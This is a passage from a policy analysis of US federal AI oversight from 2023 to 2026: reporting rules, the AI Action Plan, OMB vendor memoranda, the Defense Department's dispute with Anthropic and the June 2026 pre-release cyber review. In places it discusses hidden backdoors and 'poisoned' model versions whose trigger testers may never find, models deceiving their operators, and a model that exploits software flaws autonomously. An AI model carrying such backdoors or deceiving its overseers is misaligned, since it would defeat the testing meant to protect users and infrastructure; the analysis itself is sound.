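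The review posed little risk to NIST's guidance, because the guidance imposed no duties. But in July 2025, the White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published that voluntary guide in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order, so revoking the order could not have affected it.

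The 2023 order's framework for screening synthetic DNA orders also survived. It is meant to make it harder for customers to buy the genetic material for a dangerous pathogen, and it works through conditions on federal research money. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the framework still applied to federal life-sciences funding in August 2026 and that no government-wide replacement had appeared. The framework complements model testing because it can stop someone whom a chatbot has already helped.

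### If the reporting rule had been final

If BIS had published a final version of its reporting rule on December 2, 2024, to take effect 30 days later, companies over the thresholds would have owed their first notices on January 15, five days before the inauguration. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order would not have cancelled the rule, which was based on the Defense Production Act.

BIS could have repealed the rule itself. The Defense Production Act exempts its regulations from the ordinary rulemaking procedure, but the Act requires the agency to publish its proposal, take comments for at least 30 days, and respond to them in writing. If BIS had proposed the repeal on February 3, comments could have closed on March 5, leaving about six weeks to answer them before the next notices were due on April 15. That would have been fast for a federal agency, but the rule was short and affected few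 companies.

There were possible ways to avoid a comment period. The Act lets officials issue a temporary regulation without prior comment in "urgent and compelling circumstances", but it would be hard to argue that a duty to send a quarterly email created them. In April 2025, Trump also told agencies to repeal rules that conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions, including *West Virginia v. EPA*, and to skip the comment period where the law gave them good cause. BIS could have adopted the critics' argument that Congress had never clearly authorized AI safety reports, but no court had accepted that argument, so a repeal based on it would have been vulnerable in court.

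The repeal would have been legally vulnerable only if somebody sued, and it is hard to think who would have. The companies would have been glad to stop filing the reports. An advocacy group that wanted the reports to continue would have struggled to show a court that the repeal injured it, since the reports were confidential and it would never have seen them. The legal requirement to give good reasons for a repeal has less force when everyone entitled to sue benefits from the repeal.

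Congress had a quicker way to overturn a final rule, the Congressional Review Act. The next Congress could use it against rules issued after a cut-off in August 2024. BIS took comments on its proposal until October 11 of that year, so any final rule would have come after the cut-off. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and used the act against more than a dozen Biden-era rules. The AI reporting rule would have been an obvious candidate, because the party's platform had more or less promised to eliminate it.

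That would have left supporters of reporting worse off than they are now. After a vote of disapproval, BIS could not have issued a similar rule under any later president without a new law. Courts have said little about how similar is too similar, so even a redesigned rule would have carried some risk. The proposal that BIS abandoned has no such bar attached, and a future administration could publish it again with the dates changed. (BIS could probably have kept sending surveys to individual companies in either case, because the bar applies to rules.)

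The administration could also have left the rule in place and ignored it. Companies would have owed test results only in answer to BIS's questions, so BIS would have received none if it had sent no questions. This would have required no procedure and fit Trump's instruction to grant exemptions while a repeal was pending.

Even an unenforced rule would have had some effect. Willful refusal to comply was a crime, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, long enough for another president to take office. A cautious company would probably have kept sending its quarterly notice, so the government would still have had a basic record of who was training very large models, though not of what the models could do.

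A final rule would probably have preserved full reporting for a few months at most. It would also have forced the administration either to explain publicly why it did not want the information or to ask Congress to vote on the question. That benefit is real but small when the president and Congress both want the rule gone.

### What the AI Action Plan recommended

Trump's January 23 order gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for American leadership in AI. The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text, most of which concerns matters other than model testing, such as electricity supply, datacenter permits, workforce training and exports.

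The main passage on testing, near the end in the part on diplomacy and security, recommends that the government evaluate frontier systems for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". The testing center, by then renamed CAISI, would lead the work. Other agencies would contribute their knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

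The White House gave a reason for these tests that Biden had not emphasized. Because American companies were ahead, it said, the risks in their models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. On this reasoning, testing an American model is worthwhile even if its developer guards it perfectly, since a foreign rival may build an equally capable one within a year. CAISI later estimated that Chinese models were six to eight months behind American ones, which suggests that the tests would give only a short warning.

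The passage does not mention loss of control. The closest the plan comes is a section on research, which acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with CAISI's help. Such research might eventually produce better tests, but officials could not use it to determine whether a model released next month can deceive its operators.

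The plan makes two recommendations about foreign models. CAISI should look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems that Americans use, especially in critical infrastructure. It should also study whether Chinese frontier models follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points" and should publish its evaluations "as appropriate". The plan contains no similar recommendation to publish findings about American models, which helps explain why nearly all the center's public reports have been about Chinese ones.

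The White House recommended that NIST, CAISI, the Energy and Defense departments, and the intelligence agencies "prioritize the recruitment of leading AI researchers", but it set no hiring target and offered no money for salaries. Researchers who can test frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them, so the recommendation solves only part of the hiring problem.

The plan's section on building an "AI evaluations ecosystem" covers testing more broadly. NIST would publish guidance to help agencies test the AI they use. CAISI would host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods, and the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund testbeds, where developers can try systems in realistic but controlled settings. The White House also wanted regulators to "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply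 existing law. A banking regulator, for example, might ask for test results before a bank lets an AI system approve loans. This is the closest the plan comes to compulsory testing, and it would apply to businesses that use AI in regulated industries, not to developers releasing general-purpose models.

The plan lists these items under "Recommended Policy Actions", except for the suggestion to regulators, which is in an introductory paragraph. The employment lawyer Joseph Lazzarotti noted that the plan introduced no new laws or regulatory mandates and relied on existing authority. Most of the testing recommendations name a lead agency, but none has a completion date or budget, and only the twice-yearly meeting has a set frequency. They require nothing of companies. Elsewhere, the plan leaves the decision whether to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer".

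In NSM-25, which was still formally in force in July 2025, Biden had given AISI deadlines and a minimum number of models to evaluate, so an auditor could identify a failure to comply. The July plan calls for evaluating frontier systems "in partnership" with developers but does not specify how many systems or by when, which makes a failure much harder to identify.

Supporters of testing were still pleased. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published the same day by the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) put the passage on frontier evaluations first among the things to welcome, but added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. His enthusiasm makes sense because six months earlier it had been unclear whether the administration wanted a testing center at all, and now the White House had publicly told the center to test the most powerful American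 models.

The plan also did not replace the reporting duty. It recommended that intelligence agencies and CAISI collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, but it gave officials no way to learn about an American company's plans except by asking the company.

### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, audited the plan as of August 27, 2026. It counted 103 recommendations and tried to verify each from public evidence.

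| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

In these figures, "completed" means that an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as a guide or a program, whether or not it achieved anything. The Wilson Center itself notes that the record is strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Work labeled "not publicly verifiable" may still have been done, since agencies would keep work on weapons risks or foreign intelligence secret.

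Testing fared comparatively well. CAISI evaluated frontier models under its agreements with developers, as the plan recommended, and published a series of reports on Chinese models. For the first report, on DeepSeek, CAISI tested for political messaging and found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

It is less clear that the plan caused any of this, because Lutnick had given CAISI nearly the same tasks in June 2025, a month before the White House published the plan. The center might well have done the same work anyway. The plan did add the president's backing, which probably helped the small center persuade larger agencies to cooperate.

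The Wilson Center cites the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as evidence of an "operating evaluation function". The reports are good evidence that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test models. But all three models are Chinese, so the reports provide little evidence of whether the center is following the plan's recommendation to test frontier systems with their developers. The main public evidence of such joint testing is NIST's statement that it took place.

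The audit also found no public record of how agencies used the results when buying software or protecting infrastructure. It attributes this partly to confusion within the AI industry about how much benchmarks matter. A simpler explanation is that the plan called for CAISI to evaluate models but did not call for any other agency to change a decision based on the findings.

The rest of the evaluations ecosystem developed slowly. NIST did not issue its drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies until 2026, and it reopened its consortium to new members only that May, ten months after the plan called on Commerce to convene it. According to the Wilson Center, NSF funded testbeds in fields including agriculture, transportation and disaster response. The Wilson Center also lists an initial NIST draft on security threats to AI datacenters. That draft is relevant to the theft of model weights, one of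 the subjects companies would have had to report on under Biden's order, but it only offers recommendations and gives the government no information about what any particular company is doing.

Recruitment went badly at the testing center. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that people had left the center, and its rapid turnover of directors that year cannot have helped it attract new staff. Other agencies may have hired more successfully, but the shortage at the center mattered most for frontier models.

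### The December 2025 order and a federal disclosure standard

In December 2025, eleven months after ending Biden's reporting duty, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which mainly sought to curb state AI laws. It also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The FCC had to open the proceeding within 90 days after the Commerce Department published a review of state laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

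FCC chairman Brendan Carr promised the next day to begin considering federal AI standards, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025). Commerce's review was due on March 11, 2026, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that Commerce had not published it, so the FCC's 90 days had not started. On November 29, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year as the order itself, a set of recommendations to Congress and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. The list did not include an FCC standard. If the FCC adopts one, it will have to show that its powers over communications companies extend to AI developers, which is doubtful.

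### How far the Action Plan bound anyone

On the five questions, the Action Plan scores low for legal force and better for results. It requires nothing of companies and mostly makes recommendations to federal agencies, though officials whom the president can fire have good reason to treat a White House recommendation as an instruction.

Trump called for the plan in an executive order, but no statute specifically backs it, so each agency has to find the authority and money for its share of the work in existing laws. CAISI's authority comes from NIST's power to measure and advise, which does not include the power to require developers to hand over a model.

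The plan sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to let CAISI test its model. The developer can still release the model, and the plan does not require agencies to stop buying from it. The plan also sets no deadlines for agencies on testing, though an agency that does nothing risks displeasing the president.

Agencies carried out much of the testing program, at least in part. CAISI tested American and Chinese models and published findings about the Chinese ones. Most of the guidance remained in draft, and the center had trouble keeping its leaders.

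Undoing the plan would be easier than revoking an order, since a president could publish a different plan or stop mentioning this one. CAISI's agreements with developers would continue under their own terms, as the first two did when Trump revoked Biden's order.

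## Requiring evaluation documents from federal AI vendors

Trump's Action Plan required nothing of AI companies, but federal contracts are binding on the companies that sign them. Since 2024, OMB, the White House budget office, has required agencies to use their contracts to collect test results and other documents from AI vendors. Hardly any of these documents concern weapons, hacking or loss of control. In the government's biggest dispute over an AI contract, in 2026, it wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use.

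### Why a contract term is firmer than an order

An agency carries out an OMB memorandum by putting the requirement into its solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid. The winning bidder accepts the requirement by signing the contract. If the company then breaks that term, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract for default, and a termination for default counts against the company when it bids for other federal work. A company that knowingly lies to get paid can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

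*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, describes these memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow.

Through procurement, the government can require evaluation documents only for what it buys. Agencies mostly buy models that are already on the market, so the documents arrive too late to affect a release.

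### The 2024 memoranda

In March 2024, OMB issued M-24-10, a memo on how agencies use AI. Its main requirements applied to uses that could affect people's safety or rights, such as controlling a dam or deciding who gets a government benefit. For these uses, agencies had to assess the likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions, have it independently evaluated, and monitor it afterward. For uses that affected rights, they also had to check for unjustified differences in how the system treated demographic groups.

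These duties fell on agencies, but an agency that buys a system can't describe its training data or explain its test scores without the vendor's help. OMB therefore issued a memo on AI purchasing, M-24-18, in September 2024, which told agencies to write contracts that would give them this information. M-24-10 also encouraged agencies to ask generative AI vendors for red-team results, particularly when buying dual-use foundation models.

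An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Without a waiver or an extension, the agency had to stop using any system that didn't comply by December 1, 2024. This penalized the vendor indirectly, because it could lose the agency as a customer.

The purchasing memorandum applied to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, and OMB replaced it 11 days later.

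### The April 2025 replacements

In his January 2025 order on AI, Trump told OMB to revise the 2024 purchasing memorandum to fit his policy of American AI dominance, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB issued two replacement memoranda on April 3. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers agencies' use of AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing.

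M-25-21 kept much of Biden's approach. It merged the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone. Agencies still have to test such a system before using it, assess its impact and keep a human in charge. Agencies without access to the model itself can test it by sending it questions and examining the answers. OMB dropped the separate duty to look for differences between demographic groups.

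Chief AI officers can still grant waivers. According to the National Law Review, agencies must publish each waiver with a justification and must stop or pause any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements. The vendor of such a system again risks losing the sale.

M-25-22 tells agencies to put the matching terms into contracts, including terms that let them keep testing a system after they buy it. It also tells them to prefer American AI and to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. Agencies are to consider requiring vendors to disclose new AI features before adding them to a product under contract. This partly addresses the problem that a test covers only one version of a model.

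### The "woke AI" order and M-26-04

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

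OMB turned the principles into purchasing rules that December in M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The rules apply to any language model an agency buys, whatever the intended use. They cover even a chatbot that only gives out office opening hours, though it would not count as high-impact.

Every solicitation for a language model must ask for four things:

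- an acceptable-use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and benchmark scores
- user resources, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use requires it. This can include the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made to the developer's model. Agencies can also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

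M-26-04 has no waiver procedure, but it has large exemptions. It does not bind agencies when they buy national security systems, though OMB encourages them to follow it for those purchases. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licenses and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.

The consequences for vendors are more direct than in the earlier memoranda. OMB tells agencies to label the disclosure terms "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label would also help the government in a False Claims Act case, but a court would not treat it as conclusive.

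Hickok (2026) criticizes M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are fair. The agency receives the vendor's own bias results and description of its method, and M-26-04 does not require anyone to repeat the test. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they exercise an option to extend. A three-year contract signed in November 2025 with no such option could run its full term unchanged, since M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB renews it.

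### One chatbot under the old and new rules

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on another developer's language model and offers it to an agency that pays disability benefits. The chatbot interviews applicants and recommends whether they qualify, and caseworkers usually follow the recommendation. The chatbot would count as rights-impacting under the 2024 rules and as high-impact under the current ones. The table compares what the company would probably hand over if it bid in the last week of March 2025, when both 2024 memoranda applied, and if it bid in late 2026.

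| Subject | March 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Test results relevant to benefit claims, and material for an independent evaluation | Information the agency needs for its own tests before use |
| Training | A description of the training data and its quality | A model, system or data card |
| Fairness | Evidence of differences between demographic groups, and steps to reduce them | Results of political and other bias tests, if the agency asks |
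| Red-teaming | Results on misleading, discriminatory or unsafe answers, if the agency asks | How the vendor uses red-teaming to catch biased answers, if the agency asks |
| Use | Instructions and known limits | An acceptable-use policy and user guides |
| Changes to the model | Enough detail for the agency to assess the finished system | The company's own filters, instructions and further training, if the agency asks |
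| Foreign connections | Nothing specific | Training abroad and changes made for foreign regulators, if the agency asks |

The 2024 documents would probably help an applicant wrongly refused benefits more than the current ones, because they cover errors in benefit claims and who suffers from them. The current documents are easier to produce, since a large developer has already published most of them.

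If the same chatbot only explained how to fill in a form, it would probably fall outside the stricter rules on use in both periods, but in late 2026 the company would still have to supply the four documents that M-26-04 requires.

Neither column covers whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company. The 2024 rules came closest, because they singled out dual-use foundation models for red-teaming, but the risks they named were discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive outputs. M-26-04 lists red-teaming only as a protection against bias. It also excludes agencies' work on testing methods for general use, which is the testing center's job.

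Agencies may still receive evidence about dangerous capabilities incidentally, because leading developers often describe their biological and cyber tests in system cards, which are among the required documents. But a developer can submit a card it has already published, and OMB does not tell agencies to check the results or send them to the testing center.

This is reasonable from a buyer's point of view. A benefits office has no expertise in pathogens, and refusing to buy a model would not make it less dangerous in other people's hands. OMB could have used agencies' combined purchasing power differently, for example by making federal sales conditional on vendors letting the testing center examine new models before release.

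### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the contracts through which many agencies buy commercial software, so a clause it adopts can apply to many vendors at once. OMB's December memorandum mentioned sample AI terms that GSA was developing.

In March 2026, GSA published a draft contract clause for comment that went well beyond disclosure. It called for a license to use a vendor's AI system for any lawful government purpose, restricted what vendors could do with government data, and required American AI systems. It also incorporated the two principles from the "woke AI" order. Publishing the draft did not bind vendors, who have to follow such a clause only when it is in their contracts.

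The license term matters most here because a right to any lawful use would override much of a developer's acceptable-use policy, in which the developer tells an agency what it thinks its model should not do. The Defense Department was demanding the same right from Anthropic.

### The Defense Department's demand

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic arose largely outside OMB's rules, which exempt national security systems. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's policy for defense customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company would not drop those two restrictions.

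The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first of two lawsuits. Anthropic based its position partly on its own training and testing of Claude, from which it had concluded that the model could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce them by technical means.

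Claude had also passed the checks that federal purchasing did require. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Before using each new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks. These tests were more thorough than anything in OMB's paperwork, though they were meant to show whether Claude suited the department's work.

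On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The second threat went much further than Biden's use of the Act to collect information. The two threats were also hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

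Anthropic refused. Trump's ban of February 27 gave agencies that relied on its technology six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This would have barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

No purchasing law grants authority that broad. Hegseth first cited section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left those systems open to attack. Justice Department lawyers later read the designation much more narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk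 "Designation"*, they told the court that defense contractors could still use Claude on other work, and even as a general tool for writing military software.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its defense agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation. If the government can frighten a supplier's other customers, it has far more power over that supplier than the contract alone provides.

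### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the department had invoked two statutes, each with its own route to court.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
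| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, 2 to 1, September 25 |

In California, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Her ruling left the department free to choose another AI supplier. But she judged a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies as regulation, because they went beyond the government's powers as a customer.

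The evidence about testing weakened the government's case. In a four-page risk memorandum, the government warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company could do this, and the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Such a flaw could be hard to find, because a tester may never send the prompt that triggers it. But the same is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" AI, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only difference.

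The appeals court in Washington accepted that distrust as sufficient grounds for the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in September over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

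The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now. They are still hard to reconcile, because Anthropic made similar constitutional arguments in both courts and only the California court accepted them. The Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. The California ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban, though any agency can still lawfully end a contract with it.

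The government tried to use its position as a customer to remove limits that a developer had set partly because of its own test results. Trump later wrote a similar approach into the contract terms of NSPM-11. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such punishment would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. The punishment could also make vendors less frank in their evaluation documents, since a company that reports its model is unfit for a military task might seem to be refusing the work.

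On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. They had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because since 2018 the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

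## Reviewing models before release under the June 2026 order

While the Defense Department was trying to exclude Anthropic from its contracts, concern about the company's Claude Mythos Preview model led the White House to seek early access to the most capable models from any American developer. Mythos Preview could find hidden flaws in real software and exploit them without human guidance. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for the government to examine models with such skills before other organizations receive them.

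### Why Mythos changed the policy

Few people can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and this shortage of skill used to limit both attackers and defenders. A model that finds such flaws automatically removes much of that limit.

In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren and Nguyen cited Mythos as one of the models behind the growing concern. At the time, only a few companies could use the models best at hacking, and those companies had agreed to restrictions. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) warned that other developers would build similar systems and that some would not restrict them. Ferren added that researchers had already reproduced Mythos-style flaw-finding with open-weight models.

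Defenders therefore had better tools than most attackers, but probably not for long. Ferren describes the order as an attempt to create a "window of opportunity" for defenders. Section 3 gives the government and selected companies early access to new models. Section 2 created the Treasury-led clearinghouse, which collects reports of software flaws and coordinates the fixes. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE but did not name any participating companies. The nonprofit filed the complaint in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the new rules.

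Ferren doubts that the head start will be long enough, because finding flaws is often easier than getting them fixed. School districts and water plants struggle to install fixes that already exist, and the federal government has cut the cybersecurity staff who might help them. A 30-day review will not protect a utility that takes six months to install a patch.

### From a reported 90 days to 30

Trump nearly signed an earlier version in May. According to Arnold & Porter, that draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model before its release. On May 21 he postponed the signing, reportedly because he feared the order would hold American companies back in their competition with China. The official text is dated June 2, though some websites still list the order as signed on May 21.

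The signed version cut the period to 30 days and kept most of the earlier structure. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes weeks of delay to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the program should be. Lawyers were also still working on the order after the postponement. The government has since disclosed that it holds a seven-page draft dated May 24 that includes a discussion of legal authorities between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It has not released the draft, so the public cannot check what changed.

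### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to set up the review. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although the center had agreements with five leading developers by then.

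First, the departments had to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no other definition of the term and sets no compute threshold, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered unless it also reached that cyber score.

The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting several officials, none of them from Commerce. Read literally, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, the only determination mentioned in the order's preceding sentence. Most commentators, including Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* and Arnold & Porter, think the director also decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. The difference may not matter much, since an agency that controls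 a secret test and its threshold will largely control which models meet it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to giving one agency both jobs, because nobody outside it could catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for funding. But a second review would take time, and the order allows only 30 days.

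Second, the departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It had to let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early

A developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered because it cannot run the classified test itself. Under the order, the government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model is covered but not how close it was to the threshold.

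The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The use requirement matters because the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, and a model that finds unknown flaws could help it do so. The order leaves the details of that requirement to the framework.

The trusted partners are supposed to help protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Trump set no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organization does, so that a company can tell whether it qualifies.

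Finally, section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit also covers their development, so the government cannot cite section 3 as a reason to stop a training run.

### What the 30 days come before

Much of the press reported that the government would get up to 30 days before a model's public release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and the summary of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) both describe the period this way. The Congressional Research Service instead says the period comes before release to "other trusted partners".

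As the Congressional Research Service correctly notes, the order provides for government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The public comes third, and the order sets no minimum or maximum time between release to the other partners and release to the public.

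Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on October 31 and to sell it to the public on December 1. Under the order, the government's access could begin on October 1, 30 days before the banks and utilities receive the model and 61 days before the public release. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, access would begin on November 1, a day after the banks and utilities received the model.

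The order does not address the case where a developer skips the partners and releases a model directly to the public. The 30 days would then presumably come before the public release, as the press described.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer the government three days and still be within the order's terms. Rosen and O'Brien point out that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the short time companies give them. They also wanted the framework to specify what a company should do about bad results before releasing a model, because the order does not.

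### The August framework

On August 3, a White House official said that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents and said that the fact they were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

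The next day, White House staff reviewed the framework with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Accounts of the meeting differ. Forlini's sources described the document as a current draft, and she could not establish whether it was final. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. No company has published a signed commitment.

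What outsiders know about the terms comes from people briefed on the meetings, mainly through Axios' *Scoop*:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks.
- The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them.
- Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
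- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix problems that require more training.

The vague definition may matter less than it seems, because the classified threshold could be more precise. But "national security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking, which would make the framework broader than the order.

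Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, addressing a gap that Rosen and O'Brien had identified in the order. But the order calls for protection against "insider risk" when the government has access to a model, so the limit could equally apply to federal employees. Without the framework's text, it is impossible to tell which reading is correct.

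### Open models and smaller companies

The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one because developers cannot recall published weights. CAISI's tests had found that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind American ones and would help build working exploits.

There are practical reasons for excluding open models. Chinese developers are unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models, so including open models would mostly affect American companies. And if open models trail closed ones by several months, officials will usually have seen similar abilities in closed ones already. Neither reason would apply to an American open model that matched the best closed ones.

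The exclusion spares smaller and open-source developers a review, but they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Some that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model. Such companies also had little chance to object, since the administration generally left them out of its discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

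Giving trusted partners early access could also affect competition. A security firm that gets a model a month before its rivals can find flaws they cannot, and a rival that never learns the selection criteria has no way to apply.

### The fight over publication

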